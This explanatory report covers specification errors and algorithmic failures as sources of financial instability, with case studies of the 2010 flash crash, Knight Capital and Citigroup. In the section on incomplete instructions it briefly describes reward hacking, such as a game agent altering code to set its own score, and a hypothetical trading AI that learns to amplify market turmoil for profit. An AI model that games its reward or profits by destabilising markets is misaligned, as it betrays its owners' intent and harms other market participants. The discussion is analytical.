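# Difficulty of Instructing AI Systems and Algorithmic Errors as Sources of Financial Instability

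## Instructions, errors and financial instability: the basic ideas

Computer programs place a large share of the orders in modern financial markets. Many follow fixed rules written by a programmer. Others learned to trade from data, and a few, still largely experimental, are language models that act on a goal stated in ordinary words. All of them depend on someone stating what they should do. This is harder than it looks, because an instruction that works on a normal day may cover only part of what the owner wanted. When the missing part matters, the owner may be the only one who loses money, but the damage can also spread, because one firm's sales change the prices at which everyone else trades, borrows and values their assets.

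### How an order reaches a market

A pension fund that wants to sell shares usually sends its order to an exchange through a broker. The broker's computers first run pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order if, for example, it is far too large. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of all waiting offers to buy and sell, and matches each incoming order with the best price on the other side. The fund can set the lowest price it will accept (a limit order) or take whatever price is available (a market order).

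Suppose the order book holds offers to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $9.95 and 3,000 at $9.80. A market order to sell 5,000 shares uses up all of them. The seller receives $49,350, an average of $9.87 a share, and the next seller has to accept less than $9.80. Liquidity is the ease with which an asset can be traded in large amounts without moving its price much, and this book has little of it. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity. These firms continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between their two prices. They can often withdraw when prices move too fast, so liquidity tends to be scarcest when sellers most need it.

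Large investors therefore use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a big order into small ones and sends them to the market by a set rule, such as an equal slice every five minutes. A person has already decided what to sell, and the program sets only the timing and size of the small orders.

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. A fund with $10 of its own and $90 of loans holds $100 of assets, so it loses half its own money if their value falls 5% and all of it if their value falls 10%. Lenders protect themselves by taking collateral. If the collateral's value falls below a set level, the lenders or their computers sell the borrower's position, which is called forced liquidation. The sale lowers the price further and brings other borrowers closer to forced liquidation. This is the standard example of amplification, in which the response to a shock makes the shock larger.

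### The forms an instruction takes

The simplest instruction is a set of parameters, which are numbers that a user types into an existing program, such as a quantity, a lowest acceptable price and a finishing time. The user can specify only what the program has a field for, so without a suitable field, they cannot tell it to stop if the market looks disorderly.

A program's code is the set of rules it follows. A programmer can write a rule for any situation they anticipate. In any other situation, the program still acts, doing whatever its general rules happen to imply.

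A reward function is a formula that scores results, often as profit minus some penalty for risk. Engineers write this formula instead of rules for action, and a system trained by reinforcement learning tries many actions and settles on those that earn the highest score. The formula is an objective function, the quantity that training makes as large as possible. Engineers may know very little about the behaviour it will produce, even though they know the formula exactly.

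The newest form is a written prompt to a language-model agent, a large language model that can take actions such as placing orders. An agent can act on the prompt "Grow this portfolio steadily and stay within the rules", but "steadily" has no number attached to it, and the model's response depends on associations from its training that the user can't inspect. Each successive form, from parameters to prompts, leaves more of the behaviour for the system to determine. In practice the forms also combine, since an agent working from a prompt still sends orders through ordinary code with ordinary parameters.

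### Specification errors, model failures and operational errors

Jonathan Hall, a former trader, gave the speech *Monsters in the deep?* at the University of Exeter in 2024, when he was a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. He distinguished two ways a deep neural network can go wrong. In a model failure, the system does not do what its makers asked. In a misspecification, or specification error, the system does exactly what they asked, but the request was wrong or incomplete.

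Hall illustrated model failure with an image experiment that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. They altered the pixels of a picture of a panda by amounts too small for people to see, and a neural network classified the result as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise change a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Such an error would be worse in a market because it would be harder to detect. Anyone can see that the picture still shows a panda, but a human supervisor looking at prices could hardly tell whether the new signal was a mistake or a response to something real that people had missed.

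Hall illustrated specification error with the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a factory owner asks a superintelligent machine for as many paperclips as possible and the machine uses up the world's resources to make them. The same error can occur in finance. A company treasurer might want spare cash kept safe but tell a program only to keep it in whichever short-term loan pays the most interest. The program follows the instruction correctly, but weak borrowers have to pay more interest than strong ones, so the cash ends up with the borrowers most likely to default.

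Hall was speaking about models, and his pair leaves out a more ordinary problem, the operational error, in which a fault in software, data entry or deployment makes a system act on an instruction that nobody intended. For example, a trader who means to sell 10,000 shares types 100,000, or a technician copies a test program onto a live machine.

These problems need different remedies. More training and testing can reduce model failures, and checks on size and price can catch many typing mistakes. Neither would help the treasurer much, because the program would pass every test of whether it finds the highest rate, and a more capable version would only find the riskiest borrowers sooner.

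The line between model failure and specification error is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Suppose engineers train a network on data from ten calm years, and it loses heavily in its first crisis. The network failed if the goal was to make money. But the engineers actually instructed it to score as high as possible on the data from those ten years, and by that standard it succeeded and the instruction was at fault. Classifying an incident therefore requires looking first at the instruction as the system received it, and then at what the owner intended.

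### Market instability and financial instability

An error of any kind begins as one firm's problem. Whether it spreads depends on whether the financial system absorbs the shock or amplifies it, which is how Hall distinguished stable systems from unstable ones. He also separated market instability from financial instability, although the first can cause the second. Market instability means that prices move abruptly or liquidity disappears. Financial instability is more serious because banks, funds and insurers become unable to make payments, lend or cover risks for the households and companies that rely on them. Markets can be unstable without this happening, as when a share loses a tenth of its value and regains it within an afternoon while banks operate normally.

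Leverage usually links the two. Hall's example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which he watched as a young trader in the 1990s. Banks and rival funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades. As more money follows one strategy, Hall argued, traders must borrow more to keep up the same return, which makes them more sensitive to any change in conditions. Conditions changed with the Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998. LTCM nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund had calculated its risks from data that did not go back to earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. None of this involved machine learning, which suggests that similar positions, borrowed money and a surprise are enough to cause this kind of instability.

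### Why "maximise profit" is an incomplete instruction

The instruction "maximise profit" does not specify over what period, at what risk, by what means or at whose expense. These omissions are easy to miss because profit can be expressed as a number.

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave one reason why such gaps matter when he observed in the 1970s, with monetary policy in mind, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Hall applied this to AI systems, which are trained to maximise whatever measure the reward function contains. If that measure is only a proxy for the intended goal, the two may agree at first and diverge later. Reward hacking is an extreme form of this. For example, a system trained to maximise its score in a computer game may circle endlessly to collect bonus points, or alter the code to set the score directly.

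In trading, profit is a proxy for two goals. The owner wants lasting gains at a tolerable risk and within the law. For the public, individual traders' profits are useful to the extent that pursuing them produces fair prices and a market in which people can trade. Hall worried that a trading network could learn that turmoil is profitable and so act to amplify shocks, though he presented this as a thought experiment and said he saw nothing like it in the market of 2024.

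Economists know this problem from contracts between people, which cannot list every situation that might arise. The theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart did much to develop in the 1980s, deals with who gets to decide in the situations a contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart argued that the owner of the asset does, and that this right to decide is what makes ownership valuable. Law, professional custom, the firm's reputation and the fear of dismissal also help fill the gaps. A human trader told to "make as much as you can" understands the instruction in light of these, without the manager having to spell them out. An automated trader has that background only to the extent that somebody has put it into the code, the training or the prompt. It also acts within a fraction of a second, so in an unforeseen situation the owner may be able to exercise the right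 to decide only after the orders have gone out.

The contrast with human traders is limited, since they also chase bonuses at their employers' expense, and Hall acknowledged that they are already tempted to profit from disorder. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a later speech, published in November 2026, in which he described AI agents as a possible "new age of delegation" and stressed that misalignment between those who delegate and those who act for them is an old risk.

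Firms try to complete an instruction by adding limits. Hall thought this indispensable, because a rule to buy what is cheap and sell what is expensive needs built-in measures of risk and a point at which the system gives up a losing position. But each limit is another instruction with its own gaps. A rule to sell after a 5% loss is sensible for one firm but dangerous if a hundred firms have it, because they will all sell together. Developers of language models take another approach, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system is trained on their preferences. Hall objected that although this avoids the difficulty of writing a reward function, nobody knows what the resulting function is.

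### A strategy that hides its losses

Simple arithmetic shows how far measured profit can depart from what an owner wants. Take a strategy that gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other, with each month independent of the rest. It resembles selling insurance against a rare disaster: the premiums are small and regular, and the claim, when it comes, is enormous. The average monthly result is

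0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% = 0.495% − 0.600% = −0.105%

so the strategy loses about a tenth of a percent a month. For an owner who leaves the money invested it is worse, because losses compound. One bad month turns $100 into $40, and at 0.5% a month the way back to $100 takes more than 15 years. The long-run growth rate comes to about −0.42% a month.

Now let a developer test the strategy on 36 months of past data. The chance that the bad month does not occur in that stretch is

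0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70

In seven out of ten tests, then, the strategy gains in all 36 months and returns almost 20% in total. A strategy that really does earn 0.5% every month would produce the same results. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the developer would need 299 months of data, about 25 years, and the market of 25 years ago may be a poor guide to today's.

Suppose further that a program must choose between this strategy and a sound one that earns 0.3% every month, and that it is instructed to pick the one with the higher profit in the test. It will pick the losing strategy about 70% of the time. If it can search ten independent strategies of the losing type, it is practically certain to find at least one with no losses in the test. Adding the usual penalty for returns that vary a lot makes matters worse here, since the returns in a record without losses do not vary at all.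 This is a specification error because the program maximises measured profit as instructed, but the data lack the information that would change its choice.

Borrowing spreads the loss to other people. If the owner puts up half the money and borrows the rest, a 60% fall wipes out the owner's stake and leaves the lender short by a fifth of the loan.

### How far AI acts on its own in late 2026

Automation is old in finance, but autonomy, meaning that a system chooses its own strategy, is still rare. Hall recalled that people once raced to react to economic data releases in the fastest kinds of trading, and said no sensible person now expects to make money that way. He also cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among these firms, but it consisted mostly of simple statistical models fed with recent trends, volatility and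 the state of the order book.

The main evidence on newer systems in Britain is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a Bank of England survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

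Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, too few to show much of a trend. The figure also counts small and large firms equally, although the ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. The largest firms' practices matter more, and the caution seems to hold among them. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Financial Times report of 13 November.

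In a 2026 survey, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said in a speech on 1 October, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. This is a looser test than "broad autonomy", since a system that only recommends can count, so the gap between 2% and 5% does not show whether asset managers give AI more freedom than other firms do. Lagarde thought the share might grow, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local licensed companies in July and August. It found that 30% of respondents already used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*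 lists some trading-related work among the uses, with varying degrees of human involvement.

Firms' dependence on outside suppliers has grown faster than the autonomy of their systems. In the British survey, third parties provided 53% of the highly material systems, and 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for such systems. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore introduce the same error at many firms at once, even if none of their systems trades unattended.

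The Financial Policy Committee's position has so far followed this evidence. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that on 1 April 2026 the committee said firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that pose a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise quickly. By its November assessment, the committee was examining how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that these agents could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity.

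## The 2010 flash crash: a sell order that ignored price and time

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), centres on an execution algorithm that followed its user's instructions. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, wrote the report. All times below are New York time.

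### The order and its settings

The algorithm sold E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to hedge against a fall in prices, since a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares. The contracts trade only on the electronic platform of CME Group, the Chicago exchange company, and are normally among the most liquid instruments in the world.

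Bad news about European government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later named Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the sales.

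Selling a fixed share of volume is common and has a sensible purpose. The market should easily absorb a seller who accounts for only 9% of trading, and the rule slows sales when trading is quiet. But this seller had used a different approach within the previous year, when it carried out a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

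This was a specification error. The instruction left out conditions on price and time, which the same company had included before. The software worked, and nobody mistyped the quantity.

### From the first sale to the pause

The first buyers were long-term investors, high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and at the same time sold shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and itself trades like a share. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

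High-frequency traders had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, now competing with the algorithm for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY fell by a similar amount.

With few other buyers left, high-frequency traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

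At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the safeguard stopped trading whenever a chain of stop orders was about to push the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no order could be filled. An auction then set a new starting price, as it did every morning.

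After trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the plunge. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting buyers return. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a single episode can't show whether buyers came because of the pause or because the price had fallen more than 5% in a few minutes.

The algorithm kept following the same instruction after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in the next six or seven minutes, at more than twice its earlier average pace, while the price was rising. Its selling had added to the pressure when the market was thin, but it did no visible damage once buyers had returned.

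### How the fall reached single shares

The second part of the crash took place in the stock market, much of it after the E-mini had started to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but when many systems paused at once, they removed the orders that others needed to trade.

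Meanwhile, the fall in prices had triggered stop-loss orders, many of them from small investors, and these became market orders. For some shares, the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", at prices as low as one cent. Market makers posted these to meet a duty to quote a price at all times, and never expected anyone to trade on them. The duty set no limit on how far a quote could be from the market price, so even a one-cent quote met it.

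Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices, and most securities were trading at reasonable prices again by about 3:00. Banks continued to make payments and lend, and the severe market instability did not become financial instability.

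### Why volume was a bad measure of liquidity

The fund needed to know how many contracts other investors were willing to buy and keep without a large fall in price, but the algorithm measured how many contracts had changed hands. The two usually rise and fall together because a busy market tends to have many buyers. On 6 May they moved in opposite directions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume in the E-mini was more than double the average of the previous three days, while regulators showed that the order book had almost no buyers at the worst moment.

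One reason is that volume counts the same contract again each time someone resells it. Ten trades may mean that ten investors have each bought a contract, or that one contract has passed through ten firms without reaching an investor who will keep it. Firms that resell quickly can therefore produce very high volume with little capacity to hold contracts. The sell order was for 75,000 contracts, but the high-frequency traders in the study never held more than about 4,000 between them on any of the four days examined, and all intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

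Volume also doesn't show whether a firm supplied a waiting order or used up someone else's. About 47% of the high-frequency traders' volume on 6 May came from using up waiting orders. On the preceding days, these firms had done about 34% of all selling into waiting buy orders, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best available buying price fell. They often took the last orders at a price just before it disappeared. An algorithm that treated this activity as a sign that the market could absorb more sales would have sold faster as that capacity ran out.

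### The feedback in numbers

The algorithm's own sales also counted towards the volume that set its pace. A simple model illustrates the effect this can have, though it does not estimate what happened on 6 May.

Let V₀ be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the algorithm, and let q be the number the algorithm sells each minute. Suppose each contract it sells creates m contracts of volume. The smallest possible value of m is 1, because the sale itself is a trade. If the buyer resells the contract and the next buyer resells it again, m is 3. Total volume is then

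V = V₀ + mq

and the instruction is q = 0.09V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

q = 0.09(V₀ + mq)

q = 0.09V₀ / (1 − 0.09m)

The table shows the result for three values of m. The last column assumes, for illustration, that V₀ is 10,000 contracts a minute and that the algorithm sells at its steady pace throughout.

| Volume created per contract sold (m) | Contracts sold per minute (q) | Time to sell 75,000 |
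|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10V₀ | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.16V₀ | 46 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90V₀ | 8 minutes |

The user enters 9% in every case. Doubling m from 5 to 10 makes the algorithm sell more than five times as fast, because the term 1 − 0.09m gets closer to zero. It reaches zero when m is about 11. Above that value, there is no steady pace. Each sale creates enough volume to make the algorithm sell more in the next minute, and selling accelerates until the order is finished or something interrupts it.

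The real rule used the previous minute's volume, so the pace of selling would rise each minute. With m at 10, the algorithm would sell 0.09V₀ in the first minute, 0.17V₀ in the second and 0.67V₀ in the thirteenth. The E-mini fell for about 13 minutes from the first sale, too short a time for the pace to settle in this extreme case.

The published figures don't give a value for m. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts to acquire 200, but that ratio is not a reliable estimate, because these firms trade heavily on any day and other people's contracts were circulating too. The model also keeps V₀ fixed, although a falling price brings in traders who would otherwise have stayed out. It does show that a target of "9% of volume" does not limit the speed of selling when the seller's own trades help to create the volume, whereas a cap on contracts per minute would have limited it.

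### Was the order to blame?

The day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The report does not claim that the order would have caused a crash on a calm day. The disagreement is over how much the order contributed when traders were already nervous.

CME Group objected at once, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. The algorithm sold more than half of them while the price was rising, and it accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Other traders could not see the total size of the order, and the exchange considered it a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces as was normal practice. Waddell & Reed made a similar case in a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*,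 adding that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily. Both companies had an interest in whether the order was blamed, since CME owned the market and Waddell & Reed was the seller.

Their figures are consistent with the official ones, but the 1.3% is not very informative because it compares the order with volume, which is the same mistake the algorithm made. A better comparison is with the gap between the number of contracts traders wanted to sell and the number they wanted to buy, counting only traders who meant to hold their positions. Kirilenko and colleagues put this gap at about 34,000 contracts during the fall. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly as many as the entire gap. Without the order, there might still have been a gap, because prices would have been higher and some of the buyers would have stayed away.

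The figure of less than 5% is harder to dismiss, since it means that others did more than 95% of the selling in the worst minutes. It is also lower than the 9% target. The one-minute delay may explain why: if volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 5% of the new. If so, the algorithm was lagging behind a surge in trading that its earlier sales may have helped to start but can't have caused alone. The exchange's evidence therefore indicates that the instruction contributed to the crash, but that others' reactions caused much of the final plunge.

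Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether other traders changed their behaviour under stress, a change the fund could hardly have planned for. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the first three days, and measured how these accounts' holdings moved with prices from second to second. This pattern did not change significantly as prices fell on 6 May, though it did among slower market makers. The high-frequency traders still sold about 2,000 contracts into the falling market, but they always reduced positions quickly.

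This is further evidence that the instruction was flawed. If the fastest traders behaved as usual, their small capacity was a normal feature of the market, and an order that relied on their volume was badly designed for any day with few other buyers. However, the study is not fully independent of the official account, because its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report's description of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of their paper.

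There is also a dispute over how the algorithm traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm only placed offers for buyers to accept and never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, it did not itself use up the waiting buy orders, and its direct effect on the price would have been smaller. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

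The same American shares trade on a dozen exchanges and several other venues, and arbitrageurs keep the prices together. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) mainly argue that this arbitrage broke down, and they offer "suggestive evidence" that it did. A seller in one market could then reach only the buyers in that market. Yueshen reports in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a summary for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, that prices had drifted apart between venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose links between venues failed first were the first to fall.

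On this account, the fund was also a victim, because it sold most of its contracts after the links had failed, when the E-mini was recovering more slowly than SPY. When the gap was widest, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for the equivalent in SPY. Yueshen estimates that trading in these conditions cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the order's value. This makes the instruction a less important cause of the crash, but more harmful to the fund itself. A rule to stop selling whenever the E-mini was much cheaper than SPY could have avoided part of this cost, whatever had started the fall.

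In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader whom the 2010 report had not mentioned, with manipulating the E-mini by spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before they can trade, to give others a false picture of supply. The authorities alleged that on 6 May 2010 his program maintained nearly $200 million of such sell orders for more than two hours before the plunge, and that this contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

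CME Group (2015) replied that its own analysis, like the regulators', had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is difficult to reconcile with the 2010 report, in which liquidity first collapsed in the E-mini. But Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing does not settle the cause either. His false orders may have discouraged buyers, leaving a thinner market for the fund to sell into. If they did, the fund's instruction had another gap, because orders that never trade add nothing to volume and the 9% rule could not react to them directly. A lowest acceptable price would have closed this gap too, since it would have stopped the selling whether the fall came from real news or fake orders.

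Prosecutors also accused Sarao of spoofing on many other days, when no such crash followed. Waddell & Reed had also previously sold 75,000 contracts in a single day without causing a crash, using algorithms that took price and time into account.

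## Knight Capital 2012 and Citigroup 2022: faulty software and a mistyped order

The seller in the 2010 flash crash chose the settings that its algorithm followed, whereas the failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 were operational errors. Knight's staff left old software on one machine, and a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field. Both firms had limits and warnings that might have stopped the orders, and regulators later described in detail why these controls failed.

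### How Knight's router lost its stopping rule

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Its router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's systems and split them into "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. The main account of the 2012 failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

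The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order so that Power Peg would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. The old code could still send child orders but no longer stopped when the parent order was complete, which did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

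In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. To mark eligible orders, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no label that had once activated Power Peg. It planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead. The flag's effect therefore depended on which software each machine had.

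Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. One technician missed a server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. If a customer had ordered 500 shares, this server would buy 500 and keep buying, because the counter had been moved and the old code could no longer use it to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

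Over about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning that it did not own them and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

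### Missed chances at Knight

The earliest warnings that day were 97 emails that an internal system began sending to a group of Knight staff at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Pre-market orders triggered the emails, which named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the episode.

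Once trading began, the surplus shares accumulated in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's unfilled order. This buildup was a direct sign of the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, which was more than 3,000 times the limit.

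Senior staff saw positions growing in this account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Another control stopped the router from offering prices more than 9.5% worse than the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would have limited only the price of each child order, not the number of child orders.

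Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural response to a fault that appears after an update. This made matters worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so.

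The SEC listed several precautions that could have helped, including a second check of the installation and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Each deals with one particular mistake. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a control would have been a more general safeguard, because it could have detected the mismatch between 212 incoming orders and millions of outgoing ones, whatever the cause.

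Knight already had reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its desks mistakenly used weekend test data to produce live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not check more broadly whether others could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to markets.

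### Citigroup's basket: from $58 million to $444 billion

Citigroup's error happened at its London trading firm on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm, and each set out what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. Times below are London time.

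A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in many countries. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader tried to sell a $58 million basket of European shares from outside Britain. The spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was more than 7,000 times too large. The notices give its value as $444 billion, slightly less than the $446 billion obtained by multiplying the two numbers.

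The trader checked the order's size in only one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was unavailable, so the program used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued, although other fields on the same screen showed the true value. A blank field would have been safer, because the default price hid the mistake.

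Successive controls then removed most of the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
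| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | 283, nearly all in part | $1.4 billion |

The figures are consistent except near the end, where $189 billion less $163 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The difference equals the $1.4 billion sold, which may explain the discrepancy.

The order management system blocked 58 stock orders because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. Another seven failed mostly by luck, because data were missing or markets were closed. The rest went to a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which spreads an order over the day according to each stock's usual trading volume at different times.

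Four controls suspended orders during trading, mostly because the orders were generating messages too quickly. One of these controls suspended a stock if its price moved by 15% after the order arrived, and it caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

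The algorithm's slow schedule did the most to limit the damage. When the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after almost 14 minutes of selling, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the value it had accepted. Unlike the 2010 algorithm, it followed historical volume, so its own sales could not make it sell faster.

### Why 711 warnings did not stop the order

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time, so the full list filled about 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks. The window offered "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list.

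The most useful warning was a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million. It should have displayed the total value, but because market data were missing, it displayed only a message that the total could not be found, and that message was at the bottom of the list. The missing data weakened both the field that the trader relied on and the warning that might have exposed the mistake.

Traders had probably also learned to dismiss the window. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, the trader involved indicated that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market.

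Poor design was only part of the problem. A last window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", correctly showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". This is a strong argument for limits that work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

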